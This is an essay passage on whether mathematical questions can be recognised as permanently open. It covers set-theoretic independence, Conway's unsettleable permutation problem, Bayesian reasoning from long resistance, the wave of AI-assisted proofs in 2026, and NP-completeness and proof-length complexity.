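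Skolem and Tarski guessed correctly, a rare case of people identifying an independent question decades before the proof. Gödel proved half of the independence result in 1938. He built a restricted universe of sets in layers, each containing only sets definable from the layers below. The axioms of ZFC hold in this universe, and it contains few enough sets of whole numbers for the continuum hypothesis to hold too. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot refute the hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it either, using a method called forcing, which adds extra sets to a model of the axioms.

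These independence proofs don't indicate whether the continuum hypothesis is true. By contrast, anyone who trusts a formal system can see that its Gödel sentence is true by following the proof that the sentence is independent. Van Atten and Kennedy conclude that either some evident new axiom settles the continuum hypothesis or human reason cannot settle it. They argue that reason would need such an axiom because any convincing proof would start from assumptions that one could add to ZFC.

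*Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, 1999) recounts that from 1947 Gödel urged mathematicians to look for a new axiom, mainly among axioms stating that very large infinite sets exist. In 1938 he had written that the assumption that his restricted universe contains every set seemed consistent in an "absolute" sense, even if one added stronger axioms of infinity. But in 1961 Dana Scott proved that one such axiom, which states that a measurable cardinal exists, refutes the assumption. This gave some reason for optimism, because anyone who accepts the axiom has an answer to a question that ZFC leaves open.

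Koellner writes that Gödel at first thought his work in set theory had produced a plausible example of an absolutely undecidable statement, and hoped somebody would prove that it was one. Gödel later hoped for a theorem that no such statements exist.

The same kind of axiom has not settled the continuum hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay proved in the 1960s that measurable cardinals and similar axioms leave it undecided. Feferman (1997), in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, wrote that this apparently blocks a vast number of proposed solutions. But he gave more weight to a philosophical doubt about what the hypothesis refers to than to the history of failure. His reason, which Michael Rathjen quotes, was that the concept of an arbitrary set is "vague or underdetermined". If so, the continuum hypothesis has no answer to discover. Feferman called this a gut feeling, though one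 based on history and philosophy.

Feferman also turned his position into a mathematical conjecture. It concerns a theory that uses ordinary logic for the parts of mathematics he considered definite and a more cautious logic for the rest. In the cautious logic, "X or not X" is not automatically true, so a statement X counts as definite only if the theory proves "X or not X". *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (Rathjen, 2016) proved his conjecture that the continuum hypothesis is indefinite in such a theory. This shows that Feferman's position is coherent and can be stated exactly. It gives little reason to accept the position, because the choice of logic already reflects his view of which concepts are clear. A critic can add that "clear enough to make a question definite" is itself a rather vague standard.

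Franzén (1997) replied to Feferman in *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH* that anyone who suspects the continuum hypothesis of being inherently vague must also suspect that no convincing principle will ever settle it. Feferman's doubt therefore includes a prediction about future mathematics. The independence proofs do not support that prediction on their own, since they would still hold if someone found a convincing axiom next year. Physicists stopped asking how fast the Earth moves through the aether because they had a successful theory without an aether. Most mathematicians still use the concept of an arbitrary set of real numbers every day, so they have no similar reason to give up on the continuum hypothesis.

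## Long resistance and the lack of a reason as signs of permanent openness

People often suspect, without an independence proof, that a problem will stay open forever. Some see no reason why the statement should have a proof. Others point out that able people have tried to prove it for a very long time. Neither sign proves that the problem will stay open, but either could be good evidence.

### Conway's amusical permutation

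The English mathematician John Conway made the most detailed case for treating long resistance as a sign that a question is permanently open. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), he called a statement unsettleable if set theory can neither prove nor refute it, and looked for the simplest true example.

His candidate uses a rule much like the one in the Collatz conjecture. If a number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If it is odd, multiply it by 3/4 and round to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, this gives

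8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51, 38, 57, 43, 32, 48, 72, …

Every number has exactly one predecessor under this rule, so one can also run it backwards: 8 comes from 11, 11 from 15, and 15 from 10. Mathematicians call such a rule a permutation. Under a permutation, a sequence can never enter a loop that it was not part of from the start, so the sequence from 8 either comes back to 8 or goes on forever without repeating a number. The sequence from 4 does come back: 4, 6, 9, 7, 5, 4. Conway knew of three other closed cycles, with one, two and twelve numbers. *Cycles and divergent trajectories for a class of permutation sequences* (Simons, 2022) reports that Lothar Collatz had studied the same permutation, and gives computational evidence, but no proof, that the sequence from 8 never closes.

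If large numbers in the sequence are even about half the time, two typical steps multiply a number by 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8. The average growth is therefore √(9/8), or about 1.06, per step, and about 2.03 over twelve steps. Conway named the permutation "amusical" because twelve notes on a piano make an octave, which doubles the frequency. Running the rule backwards also makes numbers grow on average, by a factor of 32/27 every three steps.

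Conway reported that the sequence starting from 8 had passed 10^400 in both directions. A later calculation took it past 10^5000 after 200,000 steps, which is close to the average growth rate's prediction of about 10^5100.

If each step is treated as a coin toss between even and odd, a short calculation shows how unlikely a return is. The reciprocal, 1/n, is multiplied by 2/3 when n is even and by 4/3 when n is odd. These factors average 1, so the reciprocal neither grows nor shrinks on average. The chance of n ever falling to 1/F of its present size is therefore at most about 1/F, since a larger chance would make the reciprocal grow on average. For a sequence that has reached 10^400, the chance of ever returning to 8 is less than 1 in 10^399. Conway called statements with this kind of support "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious".

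Conway admitted one oddity in a footnote. Between its 1,981st and 2,208th steps, the sequence from 82 falls by a factor of more than 75,989, although the average rate predicts that it should grow by a factor of about half a million. He wrote that this casts some doubt on the probabilistic arguments, but the doubt seems small. In the coin-toss model, a fall this large has a chance of at most about 1 in 75,989 after any given step, whether one runs the rule forwards or backwards. Conway's graphs follow six sequences for 200,000 steps in each direction, or 2.4 million steps in all, so one such fall is not surprising.

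### Why Conway expected no proof

Conway's argument that the statement about 8 is unsettleable goes roughly like this:

1. It is almost certainly true that the sequence from 8 never comes back to 8.
2. If this is true, reliable axioms cannot refute it.
3. A proof would need some reason why the sequence cannot come back, and there seems to be none apart from the odds. A theorem that almost all large numbers tend to grow would not be enough. A million steps forward from 8 might, by coincidence, lead to the same number as rather more steps backward from 8, and then the cycle would close.
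4. So there is no reason to expect a proof from the axioms of set theory or any likely extension of them.

Conway also claimed that nobody can prove that the statement is unsettleable, that nobody can prove this second claim either, and so on. Part of this follows from the statement's logical form. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that set theory cannot refute the statement would also prove it. So any axioms that could show that set theory cannot settle the statement are strong enough to settle it themselves.

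This makes Conway's claim hard to test. A proof about the sequence from 8 would refute it, but if he is right, no proof will ever confirm it. Nobody seems to have refuted it. In January 2026, *Determinants of modular Collatz graphs and variants* still listed the same four closed cycles, with "probably no others".

Conway did have a proof for a related game. The player starts with a whole number, multiplies it by the first fraction in a list of 24 that gives a whole number, and repeats. For any consistent axioms that include enough arithmetic, some starting number never leads to 1, although the axioms cannot prove this. That number encodes a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms, so the game reaches 1 only if they are inconsistent. John Rickard later cut the list to seven fractions.

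Very simple rules can therefore lead to unsettleable questions. But Conway designed this game so that it could encode any computation, and then chose a starting number that encodes a question Gödel had already shown to be unprovable. Nobody has found such an encoding in the sequence from 8. Chaitin's theorem about strings of 0s and 1s is a closer parallel, because nearly all long strings are complex but a formal system cannot prove that any particular one is. However, Chaitin proved that no such proof is possible, whereas Conway inferred that the question about 8 is unsettleable from not being able to see how a proof could go.

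### Finding no reason and there being none

Conway mentioned that before Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, some people had speculated that it was unprovable. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. It would have passed Conway's test quite well. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that in 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for the theorem, which relied on plausible estimates and was not a proof.

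In a simple version of such an argument, there are about N² ways to choose a and b of size around N. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ is then around Nⁿ, and roughly one in N^(n−1) numbers of that size is an nth power, so one would expect about N^(3−n) solutions. For n = 5 this is 1/N², which is one in a million when N is 1,000 and keeps shrinking as N grows. Someone in 1990 could have concluded that the lack of solutions was just a matter of probability, and that nobody should expect a proof.

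That would have been a mistake, because there is a reason. A solution would give rise to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain type of cubic equation) with properties that Ken Ribet and Wiles showed no such curve can have. Nothing in the wording of Fermat's last theorem suggests a connection to elliptic curves. For n = 3, the estimate even gives the wrong answer, since it predicts about one solution in every range from N to 2N, and so infinitely many, but there are none.

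The same objection applies to Conway's change of mind about the Collatz conjecture. In the main part of the paper, he gave it only a "slight chance" of being unsettleable. Numbers shrink on average under the Collatz rule, so it would be enough to prove that all sufficiently large numbers eventually shrink. Mathematicians have sometimes turned probabilistic estimates into proofs. For example, Ivan Vinogradov estimated the number of ways to write an odd number as the sum of three primes. He proved that every sufficiently large odd number is such a sum by showing that the error was smaller than the estimate.

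In a postscript dated June 2012, Conway wrote that the Collatz conjecture was very likely unsettleable after all. He had noticed that some sequences climb as high as one likes and then come straight down. A number of the form 2ᵏm − 1 rises to 3ᵏm − 1 in 2k steps, and one can choose m so that halving the result many times in a row brings it below where it started. If the starting number is about a googol (10^100), the sequence must pass through a number between one and two googols on the way down. Conway put the chance that this is the starting number itself at one in a googol or more. The sequence would then be a loop that never reaches 1. Because this chance is not zero, he thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could prove that no loop consists entirely of large numbers.

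But the estimate for Fermat's last theorem also left a tiny chance of an enormous solution, and the theorem has still been proved. That chance comes from treating the numbers as random, which they are not, and a proof can use structure that the random model ignores. Conway may be right about Collatz, but his argument also applies to problems that mathematicians have solved.

The Collatz conjecture was still open in late October 2026, according to ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems. The site described a computer-checked result that at least a fixed share of the starting numbers below any sufficiently large limit reach 1, and do so quickly. Such results don't rule out a rare loop of huge numbers, the possibility that worried Conway.

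Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for exact rules for this kind of reasoning. One of their examples is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can multiply the two probabilities. This gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

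The same reasoning also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime. This is false, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and his co-authors therefore separate uncertainty due to chance from the possibility that somebody will notice an overlooked connection. The calculated probability covers only the first, and the figure of 1 in 10^399 has the same limitation. The more serious doubt about the sequence starting from 8 is whether an unnoticed pattern in its odd and even numbers brings it back to 8, or allows a proof that it never returns.

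They wanted a program that would read a statement and a set of heuristic arguments and return a probability. They listed six conditions that such a program should meet and knew of none that met them all, so "probvious" did not yet have an exact meaning. They also looked at Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, though they warned readers not to take the figure too seriously. If it is even roughly right, most open conjectures in number theory have good odds of being true and no known proof, so this combination cannot by itself distinguish the permanently open ones.

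### What a long wait is worth

It is easier to put a number on the other sign, a long record of failure. Suppose that 10 percent of problems are permanently open when somebody first poses them, and that mathematicians solve 1 percent of the remaining solvable ones each year. If S is the share of solvable problems that are still open after a given time, Bayes' rule gives

probability that a problem still open is permanently open = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × S).

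After 100 years S is about 0.37, and the probability has risen from 10 to 23 percent. After 300 years S is about 0.05, and the probability is 69 percent. It takes more than 500 years to reach 95 percent.

Suppose instead that half of the solvable problems are harder, and that mathematicians solve only 0.1 percent of those each year. The probability that a remaining problem is permanently open is then 15 percent after 100 years and 22 percent after 300. After three centuries nearly all the easier problems have been solved, but 74 percent of the harder ones are still open. Like the permanently open problems, these have resisted every attempt so far, so waiting another century does little to separate the two groups.

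The 1 percent rate comes from Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They found dates for 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. The data fitted a constant rate of about 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* had used only 18 problems, all of them solved, which makes problems look easier than they are.

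They had serious doubts about this number. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly in line with the world's population, and this growth largely hid the true distribution of waiting times. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that were proved within a few years or decades, since a conjecture usually becomes famous only after it has gone unproved for a while. Other curves fitted about as well as a constant rate. One was a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve and the rate at which problems are solved eventually slows.

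The choice of curve matters a great deal for old problems. The probability that a problem is permanently open after 100 years is 23 percent with either curve, but after 300 years it is 51 percent with the lognormal curve and 69 percent with the other. The data could not show which curve was right. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a similar list from Wikipedia and found that half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years, a resolution rate of about 0.6 percent a year. The table gives the probabilities for all four cases, each starting from 10 percent.

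| How quickly people solve the solvable problems | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 23% | 69% |
| Half at 1 percent a year, half at 0.1 percent | 15% | 22% |
| Lognormal curve from Hisano and Sornette | 23% | 51% |
| Half-life of 117 years from Bergal | 17% | 40% |

The starting figure of 10 percent is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If the starting figure is 1 percent and mathematicians solve 1 percent of the remaining solvable problems each year, the probability that an unsolved problem is permanently open is about 3 percent after 100 years and 17 percent after 300. Nobody can measure the starting figure without a sample of permanently open problems.

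Hisano and Sornette also used their model to estimate the chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024, and got 41 percent. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. 2024 passed without a solution, but the model had given that outcome a 59 percent chance, so it is very little evidence about whether the model was right.

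The number of years a question has stayed open is also a poor measure of how much effort has gone into answering it. Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of them in papers that few people read. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 of his conjectures that a database listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Some problems that seemed to have been open for decades had therefore already been solved.

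A reputation for difficulty can also reduce the effort put into a problem. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, found that the AI model GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, and did better if they presented the problem as easier than it was. People may react similarly, as the Academy of Sciences did when it stopped reading papers on squaring the circle. A problem that has gone unsolved for a century may have been seriously worked on for only 20 of those years because people avoided it the rest of the time.

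### The results of 2026

All these calculations assume that the rate at which problems are solved stays constant or changes slowly, but it jumped in 2026.

In May an AI model at OpenAI found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This conjecture said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

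The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. In September, OpenAI published a proof that they can. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed it within a day or so, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

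Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In October, OpenAI had released a proof that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought even this weaker result was "complete science fiction". These people misjudged the timing and did not claim that the problem was unsolvable, but their surprise shows that a long record of failure was a poor guide to how close a solution was.

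The Riemann hypothesis also tests Conway's sign. In 1931 the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy pointed out that the hypothesis is what one would expect if a certain sequence of plus and minus signs, defined from the prime factors of each number, behaved like coin tosses. So for most of a century people had a probabilistic reason to believe the hypothesis but no proof, even though a proof existed.

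djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The best single year before that had seen four. The author also checked whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might mean that it only does well on false conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade, so this does not explain the jump.

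Fewer than 32 solutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 is less than one a year, close to the 1 percent annual rate for a list of 100 problems. At that rate, the expected number of solutions in six months is one half.

### What a jump in solving power changes

Just before the proof, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. A constant rate of 1 percent and a starting probability of 10 percent would have given a 37 percent chance that it was permanently open, and the mixture of easier and harder problems would have given 18 percent. A single proof cannot show that 37 percent was too high, since the same formula gave a 63 percent chance that the problem was solvable. But luck at the old rate cannot explain 32 solutions in six months.

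The old failures therefore reveal much less about the problems than they seemed to, and show mainly that the problems were beyond the people and methods of the time. The same is true of problems that remain open. If somebody argued in 2024 that a conjecture was probably unprovable because nobody had proved it in 150 years, that argument is now considerably weaker, even if nobody has made progress on that conjecture.

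A failure to solve a problem with the new methods is stronger evidence that it is permanently open than an older failure was, provided that the attempt was serious. The simplest calculation puts the share of century-old problems that are permanently open at 23 percent. If 23 of the 100 most-discussed problems were permanently open at the start of 2026, they would make up 34 percent of the 68 left after 32 of the others were solved. At the old rate of solving problems, raising the probability that much would have taken more than 50 years of failure.

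A brief failed attempt is much weaker evidence of permanent openness than long resistance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released papers on 372 of them, including some that solved only special cases. A typical result took about three hours of computing. If 400 of the problems were permanently open, their share rose from 10 percent of the original list to 11 percent of the problems left.

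Even the figure of 34 percent depends on the assumption that every solvable problem was equally likely to be solved. Some problems probably suit AI systems better than others, and the remaining 68 may include many that are solvable but do not suit the models of 2026. We could infer much from the failures of 2026 only if we knew how much better later models will be, and the forecasts made before November do not suggest that anyone can predict this accurately.

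None of this affects the limits that mathematicians have proved. No AI system will trisect an angle of 60 degrees with ruler and compasses, and none will derive the continuum hypothesis from ZFC if ZFC is consistent. A stronger solver can also find more such limits. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That question had stayed open for more than half a century after Matiyasevich proved the same result for whole-number solutions.

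The jump also does not show that every open problem has a solution. A program that searches for proofs from fixed axioms will fail on a statement independent of them, however fast it runs. After a year of searching, that failure looks the same as failure on a provable statement whose shortest proof is too long for the program to find. If Conway is right about the sequence from 8, stronger AI systems will keep failing to prove that it never returns, and people will still be unable to tell from those failures that he was right.

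## Computational hardness as a difficulty that can be recognized in advance

Some questions have an answer that a known procedure would find, but the procedure would take too long to run. This happens when the shortest proof of a statement is too long for a program to find in practice, and with large instances of an intractable problem family. Computer scientists can often tell that a family is probably intractable before anyone has solved an instance of it.

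### How fast the cost grows

Suppose conference organizers have to put each of 100 talks in the morning or the afternoon. They have a list of conditions, such as "talk 3 is in the morning or talk 8 is in the afternoon", and want to know whether any timetable meets all of them. There are 2^100 timetables, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Each extra talk doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more talks in the same time.

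Some questions about enormous numbers take far less computation than others. To find the largest number that divides both 91 and 35, Euclid's method divides the larger by the smaller, then repeats this with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. The remainders are 21, 14, 7 and 0, and the answer is the last one before 0, which is 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a limit of about five divisions per digit, so two 400-digit numbers need at most about 2,000. Factoring a single 400-digit number by trying every divisor up to its square root could take 10^200 divisions.

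Computer scientists compare the number of steps a method takes with the size n of the instance, such as the number of talks or digits. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every timetable takes exponential time, because the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the gap between polynomial and exponential time as a middle ground between two other gaps. The gap between n steps and 2n steps can depend on details of the computer. The gap between a finite and an infinite number of steps does not, but it ignores differences that matter to people, such as the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Ordinary computer designs can all simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so whether a family of problems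 has a polynomial-time method does not depend on which design is used.

### P, NP and NP-complete families

P is the class of problem families for which some program answers every instance in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given number is prime. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that three computer scientists found a polynomial-time method for this in 2002.

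NP is the class of families in which every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For the conference, a timetable that meets all the conditions is a certificate. Aaronson warns that NP does not stand for "non-polynomial". Every family in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. According to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), the problem was still open at the end of November 2026. Nearly all experts expect the two classes to differ.

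A reduction is a fast translation of instances of one family into instances of another that preserves each instance's "yes" or "no" answer. If family A reduces to family B, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A, because we can translate any instance of A into an instance of B and apply the method for B. A family is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every family in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete family would therefore give polynomial-time methods for all of NP.

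In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that NP-complete families exist by showing that satisfiability is one. An instance of satisfiability is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. To translate an instance of any other family in NP, one writes a formula describing a run of the program that checks its certificates, with the certificate left as unknown variables. The formula can be made true exactly when some certificate passes the check.

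### A reduction from formulas to graphs

After Cook's theorem, other researchers could show that a family in NP was NP-complete by reducing satisfiability to it, and in 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 such families. One of them, independent set, has no obvious connection with logic. An instance consists of a number k and a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. The question is whether the graph contains k points with no line between any two of them. For example, if the points are guests and the lines join guests who dislike each other, the question is whether k guests could share a table with no two of them disliking each other.

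The reduction works on formulas made of clauses with three conditions each. Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z).

1. Draw a triangle for each clause, and label its corners with the three conditions. One triangle has the corners x, y and z, and the other has not x, not y and z.
2. Draw a line between each condition and its negation. This joins x to not x, and y to not y. The two corners labeled z stay unconnected because they agree.
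3. Ask whether the graph has as many mutually unconnected points as there are clauses, in this case two.

The corners of a triangle are all connected, so the two points must come from different triangles. For example, the points x and not y are unconnected, and making x true and y false satisfies both clauses, whatever z is. Of the nine ways to pick one corner from each triangle, seven give an unconnected pair, and each of those seven gives a solution of the formula.

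The same argument works for any number of clauses. If a choice of true and false satisfies the formula, it makes at least one condition true in every clause. Picking the corner for one true condition in each triangle gives a set of unconnected points, because a condition and its negation are never both true. Conversely, a large enough set of unconnected points includes one corner of every triangle and never contains both a condition and its negation. The chosen conditions can therefore all be true at once, which satisfies every clause.

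A formula with 100 clauses gives a graph with 300 points and at most 44,850 lines, which a computer can draw almost instantly without determining whether the formula has a solution. The reduction proves that independent set is at least as hard as satisfiability, up to a polynomial slowdown, without solving an instance of either. A translation in the opposite direction, from graphs to formulas, would show only that independent set is no harder than satisfiability.

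This kind of advance recognition seems to be missing for permanently open questions. Anyone who knows the reduction can see from the definition of independent set that a fast general method is unlikely, but nobody can tell from Conway's question about the sequence starting at 8 that it will stay open. This is partly because independent set is a family of questions, while Conway's is a single question. Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which also concerns a family, relied on a reduction too, the translation of programs into equations.

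A reduction establishes only that one family is at least as hard as another. To conclude that independent set is intractable, one also needs the unproved hypothesis that P and NP differ. For some families no such hypothesis is necessary. Consider the question of whether a program P, given its own text, stops within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text. Running P for 2ⁿ steps would answer it. Turing's argument about the halting problem, with a time limit added, shows that no polynomial-time method exists:

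1. Suppose a program H answers every such question in polynomial time.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of P and applies H to it. If H reports that P stops in time, D runs forever. If H reports that P does not, D stops at once.
3. If necessary, lengthen D with lines that do nothing, until 2ⁿ is greater than the number of steps D needs to run H and stop. This is possible because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial.
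4. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops in time, D never stops. If H reports that it does not, it stops in time. H is wrong either way.

In 1984 J. M. Robson used a reduction to prove that no polynomial-time method can determine, for every checkers position on every n × n board, whether the player to move can force a win.

### Whether a statement has a short proof

The same ideas apply to whether a mathematical statement is answerable. No algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof in a formal system that includes arithmetic. But a program can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by generating and checking every string up to that length. Aaronson calculates that for n = 1,000, even with only two possible symbols, the stars would burn out long before the program finished.

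This family is in NP, because a proof is a certificate that a program can check line by line. For a consistent F with the usual rules of arithmetic, it is also NP-complete:

1. Take any formula, and let S be the statement that some choice of true and false makes the formula true.
2. If there is such a choice, F has a fairly short proof of S. The proof writes down the choice and checks each clause. Its length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula.
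3. If there is no such choice, F can refute S by going through all the possibilities. A consistent F then has no proof of S of any length.
4. So S has a proof within the length limit from step 2 exactly when the formula has a solution. A polynomial-time method for detecting short proofs would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and similar words. This result depends on measuring a proof's length in symbols. If the limit is on the number of lines instead, each line can be any length. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that for one standard system of logic, no algorithm can determine whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

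Limiting proof length also removes an obstacle that Gödel's second theorem created. A consistent F can never prove that a particular statement has no proof in F. But if a statement has no proof of at most a million symbols, F can prove that, because checking it is a finite calculation. Sometimes F can avoid the full search. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, reports Pavel Pudlák's result that the usual theories of arithmetic can prove "this theory has no contradiction of at most n symbols" with a proof whose length is polynomial in n.

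Someone who finds a short proof of a statement can show it to others, but showing that no short proof exists may require ruling out every candidate. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every statement, and most complexity theorists believe that in general there is no short certificate that a statement has no short proof. So even with a limit on proof length, it seems harder to show that a question has no answer within reach than to show that it has one.

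Gödel asked about this problem before anyone had defined NP. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, a letter of 20 March 1956, he used φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs in the worst case to determine whether a formula of logic has a proof of length n. He stated that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and asked whether it might grow only as fast as kn or kn² for some constant k. If so, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, except in choosing axioms. A mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found nothing, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem". The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

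If Gödel's machine failed to prove a conjecture, there would be no proof of it in F of at most n symbols, whereas an AI system of 2026 that fails may have missed a short proof. If the machine failed on both a conjecture and its negation, mathematicians would know that the question was unanswerable by any proof in F of at most n symbols, although they would have neither an answer nor a proof of independence.

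How much they should conclude from this would depend on n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests 100 million symbols, about 25,000 pages, as more than any human mathematician could comprehend. But the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, which is more than 100 million symbols if the lines average six or more. A much shorter proof may exist, but mathematicians can now find out that a statement is true without being able to read a proof of it from beginning to end, so the limit would have to be what computers can check.

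Whether a statement has a readable proof also depends on the axioms. In 1936 Gödel stated that moving from one level of arithmetic to the next, such as from Peano arithmetic to second-order arithmetic, can shorten some proofs enormously. Buss explains that no computable function limits how much longer the shortest proof in the weaker system can be. A statement with no readable proof in F might therefore have a short proof from stronger axioms, so mathematicians would still have considerable work to do in choosing axioms, the task for which Gödel made an exception.

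A proof that P = NP would not be enough to build a useful machine. If n is 100 million, a computer that does a trillion steps a second would finish n² steps in less than three hours. A method that took n^10 steps would also be polynomial, but it would need 10^80 steps. Axios quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha making the same point about codes, which might become breakable in theory but not in practice.

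Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows slowly. The only lower bound he could prove was kn, and he knew of other finite problems where a clever method avoids nearly all of the trial and error. He wondered whether testing for primes was one of them, and the method from Kanpur later showed that it was. Buss argues against Gödel's optimism from two premises: that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty arises in questions about proofs of moderate length. The conclusion follows, but the first premise already assumes most of it. The AI results of 2026 weaken the evidence for that premise from past experience, but they do not refute it, because finding many proofs is much easier than finding every short proof.

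### Worst cases, typical cases and rough answers

When computer scientists call a family intractable, they are usually describing its worst cases. They measure a method by the largest number of steps it needs for any instance of size n. A family can therefore be NP-complete even if nearly all its instances are easy.

Satisfiability is often easy. Nearly all random formulas with three conditions per clause and fewer than three clauses per variable have solutions, and simple methods find them quickly. The hardest random formulas of this kind have about 4.3 clauses per variable. Formulas that engineers use to check circuit designs have a lot of structure, and programs routinely solve ones with hundreds of thousands of variables, so an engineer would be wrong to give up just because satisfiability is NP-complete.

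The 40 billion years for 100 talks is the time needed to try every timetable, and faster methods exist even for the worst cases. By 2011 computer scientists knew a method for clauses of three conditions in which the number of steps grows by a factor of only about 1.31 per variable. For 100 variables this is roughly half a trillion steps, or half a second on the same computer. For 1,000 variables it is about 10^117 steps, which is still far too many to run. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods in which the number of steps grows even more slowly, though not polynomially, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains.

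An approximate answer may also be easy to compute when an exact one is not. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. Finding the smallest number of guards is an NP-hard problem, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. But a simple method never uses more than twice as many as necessary. The museum picks a corridor with no guard at either end, posts guards at both ends, and repeats until every corridor has a guard. If it does this 100 times, it uses 200 guards. No two of the 100 chosen corridors share a junction, so any arrangement needs at least 100 guards.

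The junctions without guards form an independent set, because a corridor between two of them would have no guard. Minimizing the number of guards is therefore the same problem as finding the largest independent set. But the rough method for placing guards can fail completely at finding independent sets. In a museum with 1,000 junctions where 500 guards would do, it may post guards at all 1,000, leaving no junctions for the independent set when it could have had 500. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always comes within a fixed factor of the largest independent set. So we can't tell from the hardness of an exact problem whether a rough answer is also hard to get.

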